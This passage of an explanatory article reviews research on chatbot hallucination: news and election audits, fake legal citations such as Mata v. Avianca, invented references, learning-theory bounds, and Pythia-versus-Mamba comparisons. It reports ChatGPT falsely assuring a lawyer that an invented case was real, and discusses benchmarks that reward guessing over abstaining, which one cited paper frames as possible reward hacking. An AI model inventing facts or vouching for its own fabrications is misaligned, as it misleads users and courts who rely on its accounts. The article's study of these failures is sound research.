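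NewsGuard's audits can't measure how often chatbots invent false claims, because they only test claims that someone else has already made up. When a question assumes the hoax is true, the chatbot may simply be agreeing with the user rather than copying the claim from a web page. Because the claims come from outside, several chatbots can also repeat the same one. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports that six of 11 chatbots did so in one round of the monthly audit. They had all received the claim from the same outside source, so their agreement is not evidence that different models invent the same falsehoods.

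### Why the rankings don't agree

Two tests before the US midterm elections of November 2026 gave nearly the opposite ranking of ChatGPT and Claude from NewsGuard's.

Forum AI, a firm that sells evaluations of AI systems, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. AI judges calibrated to the firm's experts graded the answers. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of answers had at least one factual error, such as a wrong date or number. Grok had the highest rate, at 43%. On election questions, nearly 36% of answers had an error, and Grok's rate was nearly 52%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

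In the other test, Dewey Square Group, a consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven chatbots voters' questions about the practical details of voting in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, says that 13.9% of the answers were wrong or out of date and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so anyone who relied on them could have lost the chance to vote. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

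| Test | What counts as a failure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Repeating a false claim | 40% | 10% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Any factual error | about 9% | 41% |
| Dewey Square Group, October 2026 | Wrong or outdated voting information | about 10% | about 33% |

Both products changed between 2025 and 2026, which may explain some of the reversal. The tests also measure different skills, and a chatbot that recognises Russian propaganda well can still get a registration deadline wrong. Neither midterm test separates invented details from outdated or misread ones, so we can't say whether Claude did badly because it made things up or because it found the wrong pages.

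### Invented cases in court

Court filings provide much clearer examples of invention, because a cited case either exists or doesn't. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Charlotin, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It excludes mere accusations and misses fake citations that nobody noticed.

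The best-known case is from 2023, and *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) describes it as the first to be widely publicised. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart injured his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and then asked it for supporting case law. ChatGPT supplied several court decisions, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and Schwartz's firm cited them in a brief.

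Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and neither could the judge, who ordered the firm to produce the full decisions. Schwartz got the text from ChatGPT, and the firm filed that too. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said it was. In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

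Schwartz's version of ChatGPT didn't search the web, and no earlier source contained these decisions, so the model had invented them. The case also shows why asking a chatbot to check itself is a poor safeguard, because the only evidence that *Varghese* existed came from the model that had produced it.

Willison thought at the time that the publicity might teach other lawyers to be careful, but it doesn't seem to have done so. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives Charlotin's count as 149 on 9 June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. A short web note, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), gives it as 1,545 on 4 June 2026. The legal software company Vaquill reports that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States.

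Charlotin's database is still growing quickly, but the pace has levelled off. It gained about three cases a day in the second half of 2025, then about five a day from December to June and again from June to October. These rates reflect when Charlotin added cases, not when lawyers filed the documents, so a backlog could distort the pattern.

Even a steady increase in cases with fake citations wouldn't show that models had become less accurate. More lawyers use AI every year, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to check for fake citations. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because people would then have found more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weak because courts rarely recheck the citations in cases they have already decided. To calculate an error rate, we would need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, and nobody has counted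 those.

Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, analysed 342 cases from an earlier version of the database and found that 91% involved made-up cases or citations. More than half of these also contained another kind of error, such as a false quotation or a real case that didn't support the argument. The true proportion of misreported real cases is probably higher, since a court clerk can quickly discover that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real one to find out that it was misreported.

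Legal research tools that retrieve real documents should prevent many of these inventions, as web search did on HalluHard, but they still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools.

### References and quotations in print

Scientific papers contain invented references too, including papers by AI researchers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, announced that it had scanned the 4,841 papers accepted after peer review at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference and confirmed 100 invented citations in 51 of them, or about 1% of the papers. As with court filings, this doesn't measure how often a chatbot invents a reference when asked for one, because careful authors remove the fakes before they submit.

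Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) describes a test in which the group Just Facts put 100 multiple-choice questions on political subjects to paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. The 400 answers cited 86 sources that didn't exist. Just Facts and Issues & Insights both have political leanings, and readers may disagree with them about which answers were correct, but it is easier to settle whether a cited source exists. The number of answers with fake sources may be fewer than 86, since a single answer can cite several.

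Invented quotations have caused trouble for people who write about AI. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that the journalist Benj Edwards lost his job in 2026 after publishing quotations that an AI had made up, in a story about an AI agent that had gone rogue. The *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. The misattributed quotations may be real words credited to the wrong person rather than inventions.

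Chatbots sometimes cite a real source but invent its contents. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes one case. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written, and Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was actually a study of what people wrote about environmental change in poetry workshops. It had nothing to do with memory and didn't contain the 27% figure. Claude also got the year wrong. Checking only that the paper existed would not have revealed these errors, so Illingworth now goes back to the original source every time.

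### Provocative questions, old models and a missing baseline

Companies often object that testers choose unusual questions. Google said this of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint experiment with NewsGuard, calling its queries rare. The objection is fair if someone uses the results to estimate how often ordinary answers are wrong. Few people ask why Ukraine bombed its own monastery, one of the false premises NPR tested. But those who do ask have likely already seen the hoax, and a false answer could mislead them most.

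Some studies ask provocative questions and test models that are out of date by the time the results appear. BMJ Future Health (2026) reported in May on a test of health advice from five chatbots. The researchers had collected the answers in February 2025, using questions they wrote to "strain" the chatbots towards bad advice. Such a study can identify weaknesses, but it is poor evidence of how a chatbot handles an ordinary health question today.

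Repeating a published test may not show whether a chatbot has become more reliable, because companies respond to publicity. After NPR told Microsoft which Bing searches had produced bad AI summaries, those searches stopped producing summaries. Google also updated some of its responses. If NPR asked the same questions again, the products would look better even if they still failed on similar hoaxes. New questions avoid that problem but may be easier or harder than the originals.

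The growing use of chatbots makes their harm harder to measure. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people it surveyed now get news from chatbots, up three percentage points in a year, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). If error rates stayed the same, this growth alone would increase the number of false answers people receive by over 40%.

Most of these studies also have no human baseline. Journalists misquote people too, and lawyers cited the wrong cases before ChatGPT. The EBU and BBC found a 20% rate of serious inaccuracy, but they didn't measure how often a person would make serious mistakes when answering the same questions in a few minutes, so we can't tell from their study whether people would be better informed without chatbots.

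NPR's experiment provides a partial answer by comparing chatbots with search engines. In July 2026, the testers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with web access rejected the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often than the ordinary links.

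Most of these failures involve stories that others invented, so the comparison doesn't cover claims that chatbots invent themselves, which a list of links can't do. The standard for failure was also lenient for both search engines and chatbots. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with one good link passed even if most users would click on a bad one. A chatbot's answer could avoid being counted as a complete failure by including a caveat. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Russian propagandists had made a video imitating the magazine. Six paragraphs into its answer, Meta AI mentioned that it couldn't find official confirmation.

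## What learning theory proves about invented facts

A language model that has learned to predict text well will invent some facts, whatever its architecture and even if every sentence in its training data was true. Kalai and colleagues prove this for an idealised class of facts in their 2026 article in *Nature*. They show that the minimum rate of invention is roughly the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. The proof applies to base models, so later training could in principle remove the inventions. They argue that developers have had little reason to do this, because most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

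### Judging statements and producing them

The proof begins with the task of deciding whether a given statement is valid, which looks easier than writing. In an imaginary test set up by Kalai and colleagues, half of the statements come from the same source as the training text and are all valid. The other half are plausible errors, picked uniformly at random. Any language model can be used to classify the statements, because it assigns a probability to every text. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above a fixed threshold, and as an error otherwise.

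A model that does badly on this test must also produce errors when it writes. Theorem 1 of the article puts it like this:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is erroneous, when it generates text without a prompt.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test statements that the model misclassifies ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
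- δ measures calibration. It equals |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where p is the distribution that the training text comes from, p̂ is the model's distribution, and T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, 1/|E|.

δ compares how often the model produces its high-probability texts with how often those texts appear in the source of the training data. The theorem also assumes that this source contains no errors.

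The factor of two comes from how the test is built. The classifier wrongly accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because errors fill half the test and each has an equal share. Each wrongly accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ.

The classifier can also wrongly reject valid texts. If the rejected texts make up a share r of the training distribution, they make up r/2 of the test. The model gives texts below the threshold a total probability of at least r − δ, by the definition of δ. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

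For example, suppose a model hasn't learned someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model actually names a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

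A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, because that answer counts as valid in the article. But its output is nothing like training text that always states the date, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If high-probability texts were more common in the model's output than in the training distribution, the developer could lower the training loss by scaling their probabilities down a little. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so any model that can rescale this way and has reached a minimum of the loss will have a small δ.

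### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern behind them, the article turns the theorem into a number. It assumes that every question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and that each training example either gives that answer or abstains. The singleton rate, sr, is the fraction of training examples that answer a question no other example answers. Theorem 3 then holds for any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%:

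err ≥ sr − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and w is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. The error rate is now the share of all responses that are wrong when questions come up as often as they do in the training data.

Take birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The third is (35 + 6 × 18.42) / 10,000, or 0.0146. The bound is therefore

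0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 = 0.180

So at least 18% of the responses are wrong, less δ. The article's main text drops the small terms and gives the figure as 20%, but those terms are larger for smaller datasets. With one million examples the bound would be under 8%, and with fewer than about 330,000 it would be negative. This is a limitation of the proof and doesn't mean that small datasets are safe.

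The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If 100 mentions of birthdays cover 20 people who appear once each and 10 celebrities who appear eight times each, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two-thirds of the people appear only once.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data determines the error rate because it indicates how much the data has missed. This estimate is due to Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good. If a fifth of the mentions collected so far are of people who appear only once, then about a fifth of future mentions will be of people who haven't appeared at all. The model has no information about those people's birthdays. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues treat the missing dates as if they were chosen after training, which makes it clear that no algorithm can do better than chance on them. A model that memorised every birthday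 that appears once would therefore still invent dates for people missing from its training data.

They also show that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this. An algorithm could memorise every answer in the data and guess uniformly on the other questions, abstaining as often as the training text does. In the birthday example, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%. Real neural networks also forget or confuse facts from their training data, so their error rates could be higher.

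That algorithm helps explain why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. A calibrated model reproduces how often people say it, but people say it when they don't know something themselves, and the model's knowledge has different gaps.

### Capitals, birthdays and invented references

Country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound gives no reason to expect errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong. The same reasoning applies to Einstein's birthday. Errors are more likely on facts that rarely appear elsewhere, such as the birthday of someone mentioned only in an obituary or the details in the minutes of a town meeting.

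The theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. A published paper usually appears in several places, such as its author's web page, a publication server and the bibliographies of later papers. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum hallucination rate.

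Kalai and colleagues suggest that the problem is how poorly the model stores information. A database filled with titles from the training data would return them reliably, but a neural network doesn't. Learning theorists call this approximation error, which means the model either can't represent the pattern well or could but fits it poorly. Counting letters is another example, since a model that receives text as tokens doesn't receive the individual letters.

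Architecture matters a great deal for errors like these. The article's clearest example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model can't favor "her mind" after the first and "his mind" after the second. If the two prompts are equally common, at least half of its completions are wrong, however much text it is trained on. A transformer can use the pronoun earlier in the prompt, so it doesn't have this limit.

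In theory, then, whether architecture matters depends on whether the information was in the training data. No design can recover a birthday that was never in the data, but a model with a better design might well stop inventing references to papers that were in it.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already drawn this distinction. They proved an earlier version of the singleton bound, without prompts or abstentions and with a stricter definition of calibration. Their example was a post about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such posts describe something that appears only once in the data, about half of the similar posts a calibrated model generates should be false. They saw no statistical reason for models to invent references, get sums wrong or add things to a summary, where the source text is there to check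 against.

### Why the bound doesn't cover finished assistants

Post-training changes the probabilities that pretraining produced, which can make δ large enough for the bound to disappear. Kalai and Vempala reproduce a chart showing that GPT-4's answers to a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. Calibration on an exam isn't the same as δ, but the change is in the direction the theory would suggest for a model that hallucinates less.

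OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Vempala went further in a December 2025 talk, saying that post-training could in principle reduce them to zero. The title of his earlier paper with Kalai, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate," is easy to misread because the result covers only calibrated models, which developers don't have to release.

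Poor calibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) asked what a model has to give up to avoid it. They define innovation as the total probability a model assigns to statements absent from its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a model can't hallucinate if it has no innovation, which means it only repeats statements from its training data. A model with innovation almost certainly hallucinates, and more training data doesn't change that.

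The framework assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for statements about what strangers ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly produce a sum it has never seen. A model that innovates only where it has learned a rule could avoid hallucinating, and Das and Srivastava's result doesn't rule this out.

The link between single mentions and invention has some experimental support. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, first tested very simple models that predict each item in a film record (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) from the item before it. As the share of single mentions in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000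 fictional biographies and found the same relationship.

The researchers also made some models less calibrated on purpose by repeating a small part of the training data. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, with little effect on how accurately the model completed prompts. The effect depended on the architecture. T5 models use one network to read the input and another to write the output. In the GPT-2 models, which have a single network like most current chatbots, repetition near the end made hallucination worse, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%.

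These experiments fairly test the direction of the theory's predictions, but not their numerical values. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and didn't check whether the inequality held. The transformers were small models from around 2019 that learned the facts in fine-tuning, not pretraining. Kalai and Vempala reviewed Miao and Kearns's paper for the journal, so it isn't a fully independent assessment of their work.

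### Proofs that every model must fail somewhere

A different argument, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), seems to show that hallucination is unavoidable even for finished assistants. The paper treats a language model as a computer program that turns questions into answers, and it counts any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination.

The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Each model in a list, at each stage of its training, gets its own number, and so does each possible question. The correct answer to question 1 is then defined to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question n instead differs from the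 answers of all the models from 1 to n, every model is wrong infinitely often.

This result covers transformers, Mamba and any other model that runs on a computer, whatever its training data. But the proof defines the correct answers so that the models will get some wrong. Real birthdays don't depend on a chatbot's output, so the proof gives no reason to think a model must get any particular birthday wrong.

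Xu and colleagues also make two exceptions that cover many current products. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the right answers from outside its training examples, for instance from a search engine or a database, or to a model that never answers a question outside its training data. Some of the tasks they list as prone to hallucination are very long computations, such as writing out every string of a given length, and failing at those is a different problem from making up a court case.

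*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes from the infinite number of failures that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because infinitely many failures can still be rare in use. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but a user would ask one of them only about once in a million questions.

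Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, build their reply on this point. They accept the diagonal result and prove a slightly stronger version. They then show that, with enough correct training data drawn from the same distribution as users' questions, a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, whatever the truth is.

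The algorithm memorises the answer to every question up to a certain length and returns nothing for longer ones. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with that length, which makes it impractical. There are already about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better without assumptions about language. They present theirs only to argue that if a real system hallucinates, the cause must be its data or its algorithm, because the diagonal argument is compatible with an error rate close to zero.

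Their result is also consistent with the singleton bound. With that much data, nearly every question a user might ask would appear in training many times, so the singleton rate would be close to zero. Real training data is far less complete, so the singleton bound is more informative about actual models than either of the other bounds.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist, even if post-training can remove them, because developers choose between models using scores that favor guessing over abstaining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing has the higher expected score however unsure the model is.

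A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess that is right with probability q scores q − L(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above L/(1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile only above 50% confidence when the penalty is one point, 75% when it is three, and 90% when it is nine. The net score on AA-Omniscience uses a one-point penalty.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten evaluations behind four popular leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025, and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, which uses another model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably be graded as unhelpful and get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

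Evaluation practice has changed a little in the year and a half since the survey, and Artificial Analysis now gives the hallucination rate a small weight in its overall index. Benchmarks may encourage guessing, but the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience shows that developers don't have to train models to guess.

### What happens when the scoring rule is stated

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will score it. The instructions might say that wrong answers lose one point, so the model should abstain unless it is more than 50% sure. They tested whether this would change which of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looks best on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA.

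Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. When no scoring rule was stated, this check removed many wrong answers but also some right ones. Every figure in the table is a share of all questions.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
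| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Each share of wrong answers is the difference between two published scores, so rounding could shift it by a percentage point. Most people would probably prefer the checked version of Gemini 3 Pro, which gives a third as many wrong answers, but it would score ten points lower on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

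When the questions included the scoring rule, the checked version of every model scored higher at every penalty. With a one-point penalty, checking raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.71 to 0.73.

That last improvement didn't come from the same check. When the rule set no penalty for wrong answers, the system stopped abstaining and picked the better of its two answers. When wrong answers lost a point, the check improved every model's score even without a stated rule. The experiment therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that a system that knows the rule can abstain when doing so helps its score and guess when it doesn't, and a developer no longer has to sacrifice accuracy to make it more careful.

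Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine points, all four had negative scores without the check, worse than if they had answered nothing. No model was trained under the new rules, so the experiment can't show how much less a model would hallucinate if its developer had optimised for them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

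### Objections to the incentive argument

In the theory, a model hallucinates because it lacks a fact and because its training rewards it for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues don't separate these two causes by experiment. Doing so would require holding a model's knowledge roughly constant and changing only the reward for guessing. The survey by Kalai and colleagues shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but how much of the guessing by today's chatbots comes from that reward is still an empirical question.

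Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive argument. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns in text, one token at a time, so it has no internal way to detect that it lacks the facts and can't choose to abstain. On this view, a better scoring rule might change how often a model outputs "I don't know", but the phrase still wouldn't depend on whether the model has the facts. As evidence, they cite their own "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

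The oracle shows that an external check can work where someone has already collected the facts, but not that it is the only thing that can work. The criticism also leaves out half of the theory, since Kalai and colleagues attribute the origin of hallucination to pretraining and its persistence to incentives.

Their own data are also evidence against the claim that abstention is unconnected to knowledge. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions when it had no stated rule, and 43% of the answers it gave were right. When told always to guess, it answered nearly everything, and only 22% of its answers were right. If it had been declining at random, the two percentages would have been about the same. GPT-5-mini evidently had some ability to tell which questions it could answer, though not a very good one, since more than half of the answers it chose to give were wrong.

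## Experiments that compare architectures

Every architecture that researchers have compared hallucinates, but the design affects some kinds of error. When a prompt contains a falsehood, transformers repeat it more often than similar recurrent models do, and current diffusion models usually get more facts wrong than comparable left-to-right models. Few of the experiments hold the training data constant, and some of the best-known differences disappear in those that do.

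### How each design uses earlier text

To process a new token, an attention layer compares it with every earlier one and takes a weighted average of the information it has stored about them:

yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the stored information for token i, and aₜᵢ is its weight at token t. The model can retrieve an exact name or number from earlier in the text, but the amount of stored information grows with the text.

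A recurrent layer instead updates its fixed-size state after every token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use this rule:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − 2βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

The state S is a grid of numbers. The last term stores new information v under a label k, α scales down the older contents, and the part in brackets changes what the state already held under that label. At 32,000 tokens, such a layer needs about 1 MiB of memory, compared with 512 MiB for a standard attention layer.

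A recurrent model might therefore lose a detail from a long document and invent a replacement. There is less reason to expect a difference on a short question with no document, because both kinds of memory can easily hold the question and the answer has to come from the model's parameters. Attention may also have a drawback, since a layer that retrieves text well can retrieve a false statement as easily as a true one.

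Both designs normally generate text from left to right. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that such a model must fix each token in turn and can't easily revise it. On each pass, a diffusion model instead predicts all the masked tokens, using the tokens already filled in on both sides. It keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and leaves the rest for later passes.

Filling in the easy parts first might reduce hallucination in diffusion models, but predicting each masked position separately might increase it. A model that fills in both words of a city's name on the same pass could produce "Los York", and most current diffusion models can't change a token once they have filled it in.

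### An early comparison of open models

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compares open transformers, recurrent models and hybrids on 20 tasks. The models ranged from under a billion parameters to 70 billion, but the largest were all transformers. Some tasks tested factuality, such as answering trivia questions from memory, and others tested faithfulness to a text or an instruction. Neither transformers nor the alternatives hallucinated more overall. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three pairs of base models; higher is better.

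| Transformer | Alternative | Factuality | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | FalconMamba-7B (recurrent) | 36.9 vs 47.0 | 34.9 vs 35.9 |
| Gemma-7B | RecurrentGemma-9B (hybrid) | 44.5 vs 43.0 | 36.5 vs 37.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Jamba (hybrid) | 55.2 vs 46.0 | 46.2 vs 39.8 |

Two tasks did seem to separate the designs. On PopQA, which asks about little-known subjects, FalconMamba got 0.7% right and Falcon 17.5%. On MemoTrap, which asks the model to give a well-known proverb an unusual ending instead of the usual one, FalconMamba scored 58.8% and Falcon 38.9%. Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models store fewer rare facts and pay more attention to the context.

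The PopQA result probably understates how many facts FalconMamba learned. On TriviaQA, another trivia test, FalconMamba beat Falcon by 64.1% to 58.7%. Mamba-2.8B, a much smaller recurrent model with far less training, scored much lower than FalconMamba on TriviaQA (36.7%) but higher on PopQA (11.9%). FalconMamba is unlikely to have learned so much more trivia than Mamba-2.8B and yet almost none of the facts that PopQA tests. PopQA counts only exact matches, so FalconMamba may have given many correct answers in a form that the scorer didn't accept. The TriviaQA prompt included eight examples, which would have shown the accepted form.

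Huang and colleagues' appendix also contains a better comparison, between Pythia (transformers) and Mamba (state-space models). Both were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, and used the same tokenizer.

| Size (Pythia / Mamba) | PopQA: Pythia | PopQA: Mamba | MemoTrap: Pythia | MemoTrap: Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 0.0 | 1.9 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| 410M / 370M | 1.6 | 1.6 | 64.1 | 59.9 |
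| 1B / 790M | 2.5 | 7.5 | 54.4 | 50.0 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 4.7 | 8.5 | 56.6 | 47.5 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 6.0 | 11.9 | 51.0 | 47.3 |

Here both differences are reversed. Mamba does at least as well as Pythia on rare facts, and Pythia is better at following the unusual instruction. Huang and colleagues suggest that their pattern appears only after more training, since these models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and the others on more than a trillion. They may be right, but the larger models were also trained on different data, which could explain the pattern just as well.

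They also tried to control for data by modifying a single model. They took Llama 3 8B, replaced a quarter or half of its attention layers with Mamba layers, and trained the new layers. For comparison, they reset the same number of attention layers and retrained them. With a quarter of the layers changed, the two versions scored almost the same on factuality (42.9 with Mamba, 43.2 with attention), but the Mamba version scored higher on faithfulness (35.7 compared with 31.4). The results were similar with half the layers changed.

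Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned all of these models on instructions, and the gap in faithfulness almost vanished. With a quarter of the layers changed, the scores were 35.9 and 35.7. They interpret this as evidence that recurrent layers make a model faithful without instruction training. But every altered base model scored below the original Llama on both measures, so the experiment compares two ways of repairing a damaged model and is weak evidence about models that had recurrent layers from the start.

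### The same training text, with and without attention

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested the five Pythia and Mamba pairs in more detail. They first asked the two 2.8B models 200 questions from SimpleQA. Each model answered three correctly, and both gave wrong answers to the same 182.

The researchers conclude that removing attention leaves this kind of failure unchanged, but both models got nearly everything wrong, so the test couldn't show much of a difference between them. On 111 easier facts, such as capitals, currencies and chemical symbols, Mamba got more right than Pythia at every size, including 103 to 95 at 2.8B. Some of the gaps at smaller sizes may again reflect the form of the answers, because Pythia-1B got only 27 right, fewer than the smaller Pythia-410M. These pairs show no sign that a recurrent state makes a model worse at remembering facts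 from training.

Sadi and colleagues then put a false statement into the prompt. For example, a prompt might list unrelated true sentences along with one claiming that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then ask for Australia's capital. The prompt included worked examples that told the model to answer only from the text. They tested each pair on 666 such items, placing the false statement at the start, middle or end of a short or longer text.

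At 2.8B parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood 650 times and Mamba 566 times. The gap was far larger at 1.4B, where Pythia repeated it 648 times and Mamba 186 times. Prior knowledge doesn't explain the gap. Among the facts that both 2.8B models had answered correctly without any text, Pythia still repeated the falsehood on 264 of 279 items with the longer texts, and Mamba on 210. Four other transformers, from the Qwen and SmolLM2 families, repeated it on nearly every item.

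Mamba's behaviour is an advantage if the answer should be true, but not if it should match the text. "Sydney" matches the text but is false. The prompt asked for answers from the text, so Pythia followed instructions better, although Mamba was better at stating the truth. The MemoTrap scores for the same pairs also show Pythia following the prompt more closely.

Mamba may also have been worse at retrieving information from the text. Sadi and colleagues tested this by adding true facts that a model couldn't supply on its own. Mamba-2.8B retrieved seven of eight in the longer texts, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small. Mamba-370M retrieved 43 of 57, while Pythia-410M retrieved 68 of 70. As the text grew from nine lines to 31, the rate at which Mamba-2.8B repeated the falsehood fell from 94% to 76%, while Pythia-2.8B's rate fell only from almost 100% to 96%. Mamba's larger drop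 seems to be at least partly due to its fixed-size memory failing to retain a line.

If larger assistants behave like these small base models, a transformer chatbot with web search seems likely to repeat false information from a page it finds, even when it would have answered correctly without it. A recurrent model might repeat such information less often, but it might also fail to use an accurate page that corrects its own mistake.

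### Hybrids and mixtures of experts

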